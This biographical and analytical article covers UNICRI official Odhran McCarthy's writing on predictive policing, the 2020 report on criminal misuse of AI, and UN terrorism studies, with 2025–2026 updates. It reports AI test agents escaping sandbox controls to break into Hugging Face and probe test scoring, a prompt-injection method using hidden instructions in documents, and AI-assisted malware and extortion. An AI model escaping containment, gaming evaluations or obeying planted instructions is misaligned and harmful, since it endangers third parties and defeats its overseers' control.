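# Odhran McCarthy on malicious uses of AI and AI in law enforcement

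## McCarthy's role at UNICRI and his 2019 essay on predictive policing

Odhran James McCarthy is an official at the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), where he works on police use of artificial intelligence and its misuse by criminals and terrorists. The UN's Economic and Social Council founded the institute in 1968. It is based in Turin and, according to UNICRI's *Who We Are*, carries out research, training and technical cooperation for governments. UNICRI began its AI programme in early 2015. In September 2017, with support from the city of The Hague and the Dutch foreign ministry, it opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, which Irakli Beridze heads. According to UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the Centre focuses on the benefits of AI for criminal justice and the harm caused when criminals misuse it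 or authorities use it without safeguards.

McCarthy's background is in international law and the law of international organisations. He studied at Cork, Marburg and Groningen, according to *Speaker Details*, a biography on the website of AAST, an Arab League academy. In 2019 he was a senior fellow and project officer supporting the Centre. By 2022 he was a programme officer there, according to his slides for McCarthy (2022), *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition*. He now works in New York. On 1 July 2026 he co-moderated the United Nations side event *AI and the Future of Counter-Terrorism*, where he introduced himself as UNICRI's liaison officer. In the United Nations transcript, a colleague also calls him a programme officer.

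McCarthy is the sole author of one work considered here, a February 2019 essay on predictive policing. With six others, he co-wrote *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a joint publication of the security company Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, the EU's police agency. It defines malicious use as criminals employing AI to further their own attacks, and malicious abuse as criminals attacking or exploiting someone else's AI system. McCarthy is also one of seven lead authors on *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (Eira, Garcia, Louradour and colleagues, 2022), a guide for police investigators. The UN studies of terrorist misuse and the AI Toolkit, which UNICRI wrote with the police organisation INTERPOL, are institutional publications.

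### The argument of the essay

United Nations University published McCarthy's (2019) essay, *Turning the Tide on Crime with Predictive Policing*, on 26 February 2019 in a series on AI and global governance. McCarthy begins by observing that policing depends on information. Officers gather evidence and leads, process them and act on them, so he calls software that handles large amounts of data about human behaviour "a perfect partner for law enforcement". He first gives small examples, such as spotting shoplifters, locating stolen cars and searching text for evidence. He had learned from a 2018 global meeting held by UNICRI and INTERPOL that many national agencies were already exploring such applications, despite gaps in expertise.

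McCarthy's main example is predictive policing, in which police departments give an algorithm the type, location, date and time of past crimes. The algorithm forecasts where and when particular types of crime are most likely, and the department sends officers there. The appeal is that police, who have always reacted to crime, could act before it happens. McCarthy names two American suppliers, Palantir and PredPol. Palantir had tested tools in Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York from as early as 2012, and about 40 US agencies had deployed PredPol's software. He also lists reported trials or deployments in China, Denmark, Germany, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, though no country yet had a national programme.

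He concedes that "the jury is still out" on whether any of this reduces crime. He worries most about the data. If past policing was biased, intentionally or not, the forecast will carry the same bias. This may change how officers see a neighbourhood and how they decide on arrests and the use of force. McCarthy expects too much policing of some communities and too little of others whose members need the police but do not feel comfortable calling them. Public argument about predictive policing has mostly concerned over-policing, and his attention to under-policing is one of the better things in the essay.

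McCarthy next objects that outsiders often cannot find out how a tool generates its predictions or what officers do with them. He links this secrecy to the rule of law, human rights and public faith in the police, and mentions legal cases against police in the four Palantir cities. Secrecy also seems to prevent correction, because a resident or defence lawyer who cannot see the inputs cannot show that they are wrong. McCarthy does not make this point, but Lungu does in *Predictive policing AI is on the rise*, an opinion piece from the University of Virginia. Lungu argues that opacity prevents independent oversight and asks what recourse a citizen has after an algorithm flags them as high-risk.

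McCarthy writes that predictive policing could be "a game-changing technology", but that if the data is biased "the risks will trump any benefits". He asks police to use it in a fair, accountable, transparent and explainable way, and wants the people it affects to have a say in how it is developed and deployed.

McCarthy does not address how biased the data must be for his verdict to apply. Police records cover the crimes that somebody reported or an officer came across, and neither kind is a representative sample of crime. If any bias is enough, the verdict applies to nearly every system he lists, and the sensible advice would be to stop using them. If he means only serious bias, as his closing recommendations suggest, police need a way to measure it and a threshold, but he offers neither.

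McCarthy closes the essay by arguing that if even the police can lead on ethical AI, other communities will follow. He calls law enforcement "the edge case" because it would arguably tend to favour security over interests such as privacy. The premise is plausible, and success in the hardest case would show that ethical use is possible. But his conclusion remains a hope, because a hospital or a bank has its own regulators and its own reasons to act, and he gives no example of another sector copying the police. San José in California, as Lungu describes it, worked in the opposite direction. The city adopted principles for every AI tool its government uses and required all departments to assess the risks before adopting one.

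### When patrols follow the record

The essay treats bias as passing once from the data into the forecast. It does not address what happens when officers act on that forecast and write the records used to make the next one.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two districts, East and West, each have 100 offences a month. Police have watched East more closely, so the first month's record shows 60 offences there and 40 in West. The force has 20 patrols, and each records five offences a month wherever it goes. If commanders divide the patrols in proportion to the record, 12 go to East and eight to West. They record 60 and 40 offences, which appears to confirm the false ratio. If commanders instead treat East as a hotspot and send it 15 of the 20 patrols, the monthly record becomes 75 offences in East and 25 in West, although crime has not changed.

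| Invented example: running totals | Recorded, proportional patrols (East / West) | Recorded, hotspot patrols (East / West) | Actual offences in each district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 100 |
| After 1 round | 120 / 80 | 135 / 65 | 200 |
| After 3 rounds | 240 / 160 | 285 / 115 | 400 |
| After 5 rounds | 360 / 240 | 435 / 165 | 600 |

After five rounds, the gap has grown from 20 recorded offences to 120 under the proportional rule and 270 under the hotspot rule. East's share of the record stays at 60 per cent under the proportional rule. Under the hotspot rule, its share after n rounds is (60 + 75n) / (100 + 100n), which is 72.5 per cent after five rounds and approaches 75 per cent. An analyst who saw only the record would conclude that the forecasts were working.

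Two studies had described this loop before McCarthy's essay. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared the result with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac also simulated a 20 per cent rise in recorded crime wherever patrols went, and the algorithm's predictions increasingly favoured the places it had already picked. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a district with only slightly more crime than its neighbour ends up with practically all the patrols. To correct this, they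 proposed giving a discovered crime less weight when police were very likely to be in the area anyway.

The strength of the loop depends on where the records come from. Police record drug offences mostly because officers go looking for them, whereas victims report burglaries and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby. PredPol said it excluded drug crimes for this reason. Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents weaken the loop without removing it. There is also some reassuring field evidence from Los Angeles. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when patrols used algorithmic maps with arrests on days when they used ordinary ones, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested. Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, and their comparison can show whether the algorithm made existing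 practice worse, but not whether that practice was fair.

Victims' calls also give a distorted picture of crime because, as McCarthy wrote, some people are reluctant to alert the police. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) simulated hotspot prediction with survey data from Bogotá, where the share of crimes that victims report varies by district. Districts with low reporting needed more actual crime before the algorithm marked them as hotspots.

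### Places and people

McCarthy's definition covers only forecasts about places. He writes that real predictive policing has no "precogs" like those in the film *Minority Report*, who name the future offender. But by 2019 the field also included predictions about people. Lungu separates place-based prediction, which looks for high-risk locations, from person-based prediction, which flags individuals as likely to commit crimes or become victims of them. Chicago's police had for years kept a person-based list, called the Strategic Subject List.

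McCarthy's examples include person-based predictive policing. In Los Angeles, police used Palantir's software in a programme called LASER, which gave people points for factors such as gang membership and past arrests and put the highest scorers on a list of "chronic offenders". In New Orleans, Palantir mapped social networks to find people likely to be involved in shootings. His mention of a recently approved British programme fits the National Data Analytics Solution, a project led by West Midlands Police to estimate, among other things, who might commit serious violence. Its developers found in 2020 that a coding error had made the violence model look far more accurate than it was, and the police dropped the model.

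The omission matters because the two kinds do different harm. A bad map leads police to patrol the wrong street, while a bad list leads them to visit someone's home repeatedly, as in Pasco County, Florida. The sheriff's department there drew up a list of likely offenders. Deputies made random visits to more than 1,000 residents, including minors, and cited people for missing mailbox numbers and overgrown grass. Four residents sued in 2021, and Lungu reports that the sheriff's office admitted in the settlement to violating constitutional rights to privacy and equal treatment.

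In one passage about individuals, McCarthy writes that cameras with facial recognition might pick out potential offenders in a crowd, or even predict who may commit a crime from "facial expressions that might indicate guilt". He reports this as an interest of the field and raises no objection to it. Later in 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the psychology of facial expressions and found that people do not express a given emotion consistently enough for observers to infer it reliably from their faces. Guilt about a crime not yet committed would be even harder to infer. The facial recognition guide that McCarthy co-wrote three years later is much stricter. In it, Eira and colleagues limit the technology to finding candidate matches for a face, require a trained examiner to review them, and treat the result as "solely an investigative lead".

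His main evidence of bias also comes from person-based prediction, in this case in the courts. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some American judges consult it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low risk score.

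McCarthy summarises this as a finding that "the data appeared to be biased", but ProPublica's reporters measured errors in the scores. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which was also largely true. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), and separately Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. COMPAS therefore shows that "biased" has several meanings and that somebody has to choose between them. It is weak evidence about patrol maps, which involve no judge or defendant. Lum and Isaac's Oakland study would have been better evidence, as would *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, which appeared in the same month as his essay. *Dirty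 Data* examined 13 US jurisdictions that had adopted or explored predictive systems while their police had a documented record of unlawful or biased practices.

### Trials and a check of the predictions

In June 2025, McCarthy told UN colleagues that collective action should rest on "insight, not assumption" (McCarthy, 2025, *UN Counter-Terrorism Compact Retreat*). A few field trials make it possible to apply that standard to predictive policing, and most of them were available when he wrote that the jury was out.

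The most favourable evidence comes from Mohler and colleagues (2015), several of whom had ties to PredPol. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a random draw each day decided whether officers received a map from the algorithm or one from a crime analyst. The maps looked alike, so officers could not easily tell which they had. There and in a parallel test in Kent, England, the algorithm's maps predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' maps. In Los Angeles, patrolling the areas marked by the algorithm was associated with an average 7.4 per cent fall in crime, while patrolling those marked by analysts had no statistically significant effect.

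Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND (2014) found nothing comparable in Shreveport, Louisiana. For seven months in 2012, three police districts there used predictive maps of property crime, while three control districts used conventional maps. Crime fell no further in the districts with predictive maps than in the control districts. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because it covered only six districts and not all commanders followed the plan.

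The same three researchers evaluated an early version of Chicago's list (2016). They compared the 426 people the police had ranked at highest risk of gun violence in 2013 with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used a list meant for prevention as a source of suspects.

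In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked whether crimes predicted by PredPol's software, later sold as Geolitica, had happened. Its reporters Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu obtained 23,631 predictions that the software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a place and a shift. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of that type in the police reports, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1 per cent for burglary. The reporters looked only at places that police had not patrolled after the prediction, so deterrence cannot explain the low success rate.

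These numbers are consistent with the Los Angeles result, because Mohler and colleagues measured whether the algorithm beat an analyst, while The Markup measured how often it was right. Burglary on a given block during a given shift is so rare that a forecast could be twice as good as a person's and still fail more than 99 times in 100. The Markup's measure is probably more useful to a police chief, who can use it to estimate how many hours officers will spend waiting in places where nothing happens. An officer told to expect a robbery may also treat the people there accordingly, which is the effect on perception that McCarthy feared.

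### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Several of the programmes in McCarthy's survey have since closed. Chicago decommissioned its list in 2020, Los Angeles gave up both LASER and PredPol, and Geolitica ceased operations at the end of 2023. But Lungu writes that many smaller American departments still use predictive policing software, and that most US departments lack clear policies on algorithmic decisions. At the July 2026 event that McCarthy co-moderated, Akvilė Giniotienė of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism listed predictive policing among the current uses of AI by security agencies. According to the United Nations transcript, she also warned that without proper governance such tools might fail the human rights tests of necessity and proportionality.

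Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime if objective, verifiable facts already link the person to it. The Act classes systems that combine profiling with other evidence as high-risk and requires documentation and oversight for them. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave place-based forecasts outside the ban in principle. The Act therefore generally permits the place-based forecasting that McCarthy described, along with its feedback loop, and bans only the crudest form of person-based prediction, which his definition left out.

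Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. In *Automated Racism* (February 2025), Amnesty International UK counted 32 police forces that had used geographic prediction and 11 that had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour, and called for a ban on both. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project to find out whether official data could identify people likely to kill; the ministry said the work was for research only. That August the government announced an initial £4 million for a detailed crime map of England and Wales, due to be running by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to forecast where knife crime and antisocial behaviour will occur. It would come close to the national place-based programme that McCarthy could not find in any country in 2019. Whether it avoids the feedback loop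 will depend on how much of its data comes from victims rather than patrols, and on whether its designers correct for the difference.

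## The 2020 report on criminal uses and abuses of AI

McCarthy's next major publication, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, was released on 19 November 2020 and dealt with the use of AI by criminals rather than police. It began from the question of whether anyone had seen criminals abuse AI. Vincenzo Ciancaglini, Craig Gibson and David Sancho of Trend Micro wrote it with McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. They also drew on a workshop that the three bodies held in March 2020 for cybercrime investigators and other specialists.

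The report does not attribute any chapter to an individual, so no passage can be credited to McCarthy alone. Trend Micro presumably ran the searches of its own databases. A disclaimer states that the opinions in the report do not necessarily reflect UNICRI's views. In the joint press release published by UNICRI (2020), Irakli Beridze, not McCarthy, spoke for the institute.

### Use and abuse, present and future

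The report distinguishes between the use and abuse of AI, and between the present and the future. The present covers documented cases and research, while the future covers scenarios for which there was no evidence yet.

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Software that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots | Software that conducts the first emails of a scam |
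| Abuse | Commands to a smart assistant, played through a hijacked speaker | Road markings that trap a self-driving car |

The report's "present" category is loose, because much of what it contains came from security researchers. IBM researchers, for example, built DeepLocker to show that a neural network could conceal a piece of malware's target. DeepExploit, a tool for testing defences, learns by trial and error which attacks work on which systems. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol acknowledge that the attacks they describe are "mostly theoretical".

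The authors do not always keep to their own definitions. They discuss malware that calls on a commercial AI service under the heading "Abusing AI Cloud Services", although by their definition this would be use. They call deepfakes a malicious use at the start of the case study and an abuse a few pages later. The difference matters in practice because a company can protect its own AI system against abuse by securing it, but has no control over the AI that a criminal uses to deceive its staff. UNICRI's 2021 report on terrorism and AI builds on this report, including its definitions.

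### The search for AI in malware

The most original part of the report is a search for AI inside real malware. The team wrote detection rules in YARA, a language for describing files by the text and code they contain. The rules looked for traces of TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner, three popular machine-learning frameworks. The team ran them over files held by VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus engines. To avoid false alarms, they counted a file only if at least two engines had flagged it as malicious. (The rules printed in the appendix require more than two.) The first attempts produced several matches, all of them false alarms, and the refined rules matched no files.

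Malware can also use AI that runs in the cloud, so the team listed the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and other cloud companies, and the web addresses programs use to reach them. They searched for those addresses in two Trend Micro datasets, one on how past malware samples behaved and the other on connections that malicious software had made from infected machines, and again found nothing. They suggested that criminals might avoid such services because of the cost, or because the connections could expose them.

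The authors rightly say they cannot prove that no malware uses machine learning. The first search gives another reason for caution because it counted only files that antivirus engines had already recognised. One of AI's main attractions for a malware writer is that it might help a file evade those engines, so the search would have missed the most successful cases. Neither search could detect malware written with AI's help, because the finished program need not contain a framework or contact a service.

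On criminal forums, a program called XEvil 4.0, which uses neural networks to solve CAPTCHAs, rented for 4,000 roubles a week, then about $54. Other sellers advertised bots that imitate human listeners on Spotify to earn money from songs, and a tool said to clone a voice from a five-second recording. These are early examples of AI in crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools to people who lack the skill to make them. But the advertisements are poor evidence that the products worked, and the report describes the number of forum discussions about AI as "not significant yet". Martin Roesler of Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, made a stronger claim in the press release, saying that criminals had always been early adopters of technology and that AI was "no different".

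### The deepfake case study

The report ends with a long study of deepfakes. Many came from a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one generating images and the other trying to tell them from real ones, so that both improved. Deepfakes also improved in response to detection outside the laboratory. In 2018 researchers noticed that people in deepfake videos did not blink normally, and soon after they published this, deepfakes with better blinking appeared.

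Most of the harm from deepfakes in 2020 was sexual. The company Deeptrace had found about 15,000 deepfake videos online in September 2019, and 96 per cent of them were pornographic. In the best-known fraud, in March 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a caller imitated his superior's voice. The public evidence that the voice was synthetic came from the firm's insurer. In another case, criminals spliced together audio from an interview with a former Europol director, without using AI, and tried to use it to extort €10,000.

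The authors suggest three reasons why criminals had made so little use of deepfakes: viewers and platforms usually exposed a fake quickly, a convincing one took skill to make, and older methods were cheaper and worked well. The first reason applies to a public video but not to a private phone call, where the fake has to fool one employee only until the money is gone. The authors expected the second reason to stop applying, and it has. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Many large thefts still begin with an ordinary lie, so the third reason continues to apply.

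One of the report's seven scenarios for the future was the use of deepfakes in child sexual abuse, and this forecast has proved accurate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

### The recommendations

The recommendations come under five headings: AI for good, further research, secure design, policy and outreach. The authors want police and security companies to use AI against crime and to have the threat assessed regularly. They ask developers to build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, and governments to write rules that do not depend on a particular technology. They also call for "responsible AI innovation", a phrase that UNICRI and INTERPOL later used in the title of their AI Toolkit. The case study advises people who get a suspicious phone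 call to hang up and call back.

The strangest recommendation is to "de-escalate politically loaded rhetoric" about the use of AI for cybersecurity, which the report says can obstruct companies and police. The report gives no example of such rhetoric, and the phrase could cover legitimate objections to surveillance as well as exaggerated fears. The same list also recommends ethical guidelines, effective oversight and informed public debate, but the stated purpose of the debate is "to generate public consent", which assumes its outcome. In his essay of the previous year, McCarthy had been more open, because he wanted affected communities to have a say.

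### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The authors' best forecast was about AI-generated text. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was five months old, and ChatGPT was two years away, when they wrote that such technology could be "the next deepfake" in its impact. They expected criminals to use it to phish in less common languages, imitate an executive's writing style and produce code they could not write themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported a case that closely fits the last prediction. A seller who seemed unable to write ransomware unaided had built it with Claude and was offering it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200.

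The forecast of scams at scale was also largely right. In the 2020 scenario, software handles the first three email exchanges and passes on only the victims who seem likely to pay. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested part of this by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received messages that AI had researched and written, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic spam. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders about romance scams, and the interviews suggested that 87 per cent of the labour was routine conversation suited to automation. In a small week-long experiment, 46 per cent of participants did what an AI correspondent asked, compared with 18 per cent for a human one.

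It is harder to establish how much fraud now involves AI. Europol's *Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* and *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment*, both from 2025, describe AI as a tool that helps criminals reach more victims with more convincing messages. Both are mainly qualitative, and Europol is judging a forecast that it helped to write. The FBI's complaint centre counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 per cent of all reported losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims often cannot tell whether AI produced a voice or message.

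Malware that calls AI services, which the team looked for but did not find in 2020, now exists. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. It used a language model hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to write the commands it then ran on the victim's computer. Google also described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's own model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Neither was a finished program used by a criminal gang. The 2020 report was right to recommend monitoring such connections, since AI companies can watch for misuse of their services and close accounts.

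AI-supported ransomware has developed differently from the report's forecast, which described malware that would spread by itself, choose its targets intelligently and disable their defences. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Anthropic reported the same month that one criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to decide which data to steal and how much to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. AI had improved the targeting, as the report predicted, but a person still directed the operation.

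Company reports show that such cases occur but not how common they are, because Google and Anthropic see mainly the misuse of their own products and choose what to publish. Studies of criminal forums suggest a slower change than the company reports do. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who co-wrote the 2020 report, returned to the forums for Trend Micro in 2023 and 2024 and found that criminals were adopting AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. Many supposed criminal chatbots were ordinary models with their safety rules bypassed. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas (2026) examined forum discussions since the release of ChatGPT and found little sign that AI was turning unskilled users into capable hackers. AI had spread mostly in activities that were already automated, such as running social media bots.

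Forum posts reveal more about ordinary offenders than about the most capable groups, which have little reason to discuss their methods in front of strangers. The technology is also changing faster than researchers can study it. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer writing for the South Korean outlet iNews24, cites a case Google disclosed in September 2026, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login credentials in less than six hours.

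### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole a record $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, a test case for the report's other category, abuse. American agencies blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) sets out the company's account. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test containing malware, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.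 On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used this access to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still moving funds nearly four hours after they began.

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI." He adds in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that no other step needed an AI model. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on the criminals' AI. Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* that Zhao thinks AI is helping the attackers behind those hacks. Lee also thought the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, but only because Binance was such a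 difficult target. Binance's account better supports Segal's view, since fake recruiters and stolen passwords are old methods.

Whether the theft counts as abuse under the 2020 report's definition depends on how the hackers used the AI tool, which the published accounts do not explain. It would be abuse if they deceived the tool, for example by the method Lee describes, in which an AI assistant reads a document containing a hidden instruction and follows it as if it came from its employer. But the hackers may simply have used the engineer's access, in which case the tool did what it would have done for any employee. They would then have exploited the tool's permissions without breaking or circumventing the AI.

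The report's example of the hijacked speaker covers this second possibility better than its definition does, because the smart assistant also works correctly but follows the wrong person's commands. In either case, the theft was also a malicious use, since AI helped the hackers reach their target, so a single act can fall into both categories. An attack on the software project Nx in August 2025 had already combined them on a smaller scale, with malware that used AI tools installed on developers' computers to search for passwords and other secrets.

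The theft also bears on the recommendation to use AI as a crime-fighting tool. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) records that Binance had deployed more than 100 AI models for this purpose, and that they blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026. Those systems were meant to protect customers from scams, but the hackers targeted its staff. The 2020 report's less prominent advice to design AI systems securely was more relevant here. Lee's version is to give each AI tool only the access its task requires, which limits the damage if the tool is deceived.

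### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in three months earlier, in July 2026, fits neither category. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR concluded that most of the activity seemed aimed at learning how the test was scored.

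The incident was neither malicious use nor malicious abuse of AI, because no criminal had set the agents to work or attacked an AI system. To the victim, however, it looked much like a crime. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system had gained unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, which the company had detected largely with its own AI. Until OpenAI published its account five days later, an investigator would have had good reason to look for a criminal. The techniques would not have ruled one out, since SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods.

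A defender of the 2020 report could fairly reply that a police agency was writing about crime and that this was an accident, since hacking offences generally require intent. That leaves open who is responsible when nobody intended the harm. California has turned to civil law. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and public nuisance, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

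The 2020 report mentioned a possible loss of control as AI automates more of everyday life, but treated it as an opening for attackers. It also recommended developing and testing AI in a "sandbox", a secured and controlled environment, to protect data and make systems more accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI needed its sandbox for a different purpose, which was to contain the AI itself.

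## UN work on terrorist and CBRN misuse of AI

In 2021 UNICRI extended its work on criminal uses of AI to terrorism, in partnership with the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), part of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT). Their main report, *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), examines whether terrorists are likely to adopt AI and how they might use it. It names no individual authors, but its "point of departure" is the 2020 report that McCarthy co-wrote. A companion study looks at how police can use AI against terrorists online.

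McCarthy had some part in this work, though its extent is unclear. He presented both studies to students in March 2022, according to OSCE Academy in Bishkek's *Guest Lecture titled "Threats, opportunities and challenges of AI counter terrorism"* (2022). In the United Nations transcript of the July 2026 event, he says he has been part of the work since those first studies. He does not appear to have published anything under his own name on AI and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the views on that subject below are those of the two institutions.

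### The expert panel

UNICRI and UNCCT relied mainly on desk research, using articles, official reports and news stories. On 9 February 2021 they held an online meeting of experts to review the draft and help with its recommendations. They asked 27 participants from governments, companies, universities and international organisations how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously. Twelve (44 per cent) answered "very likely" and 15 (56 per cent) answered "somewhat likely".

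The participants gave four reasons for concern. First, AI was becoming available to people without money or expertise. Second, it would let attackers launch many attacks at once. Third, even a failed attack could spread fear, and terrorists, unlike the authorities, did not have to worry about human rights. Fourth, hospitals, power suppliers and other essential services increasingly depended on data and software that attackers could target.

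These are reasonable concerns, but the vote adds little to them. The published question has no time limit and does not specify how serious the use must be, so one propagandist using an image generator at any point in the future would be enough to prove all 27 participants right. The panel also included people from Trend Micro and Europol, which had produced the 2020 report with UNICRI, so it was not independent of that earlier work. A small invited group can find mistakes in a draft and suggest dangers its writers have missed, but it cannot establish how likely those dangers are.

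UNICRI and UNCCT warn of "stakes and agendas" in this debate. The phrase comes from the Dutch security researcher Renske van der Veer, who observes that consultants and other private companies may benefit from alarm about problems they are paid to solve. The warning applies to UNICRI and UNCCT's own panel, which included the cybersecurity companies Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and Link11, and to some of their evidence. The claim that Islamic State was developing self-driving cars to replace suicide bombers, for example, came from the chief research officer of F-Secure, another security company. Public bodies have interests too, as Saudi Arabia paid for the study, which recommends more research and training of the kind UNICRI and UNCCT provide.

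In June 2025 the Indian newspaper Business Standard ran a story, *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025), that described the study as a new report from May 2025. The experts had voted in its survey four years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The headline attributed the answer of 12 people to the UN, although the study carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily reflect the UN's views.

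### The three scenarios

The panel also scored three fictional scenarios on a scale from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Scenario | What AI does in it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers secretly spoil a hospital's vaccine supply and discredit the prime minister | Identifies a staff member, guesses a password, decrypts files and fakes a voice | 3.1 |
| Five drones kill a critic of a terrorist group in a crowded square | Recognises the victim's face | 2.8 |
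| Terrorists bomb a capital city and plan to escape across the border | Blends two faces into one passport photograph | 3.8 |

The passport scenario probably deserved to be placed first. Its terrorists buy the AI product from a criminal gang and attack with ordinary bombs. Researchers had already shown that blended photographs could deceive border officers and machines, and Germany had tightened its passport photograph rules in 2020. The drone attack depended on a weapon that, as UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledge, nobody sold ready-made.

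The vaccine scenario looks overrated because it depends on eight steps all succeeding. The attackers must get into a camera network, identify a suitable employee, guess her password, decrypt the files, change the temperature, silence the alarms, erase the records and make the public believe a fake recording. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 17 per cent of the time (0.8^8). The decryption step also has weak support. The experiments on AI and encryption that UNICRI and UNCCT cite were about concealing messages, not breaking the encryption a hospital would use.

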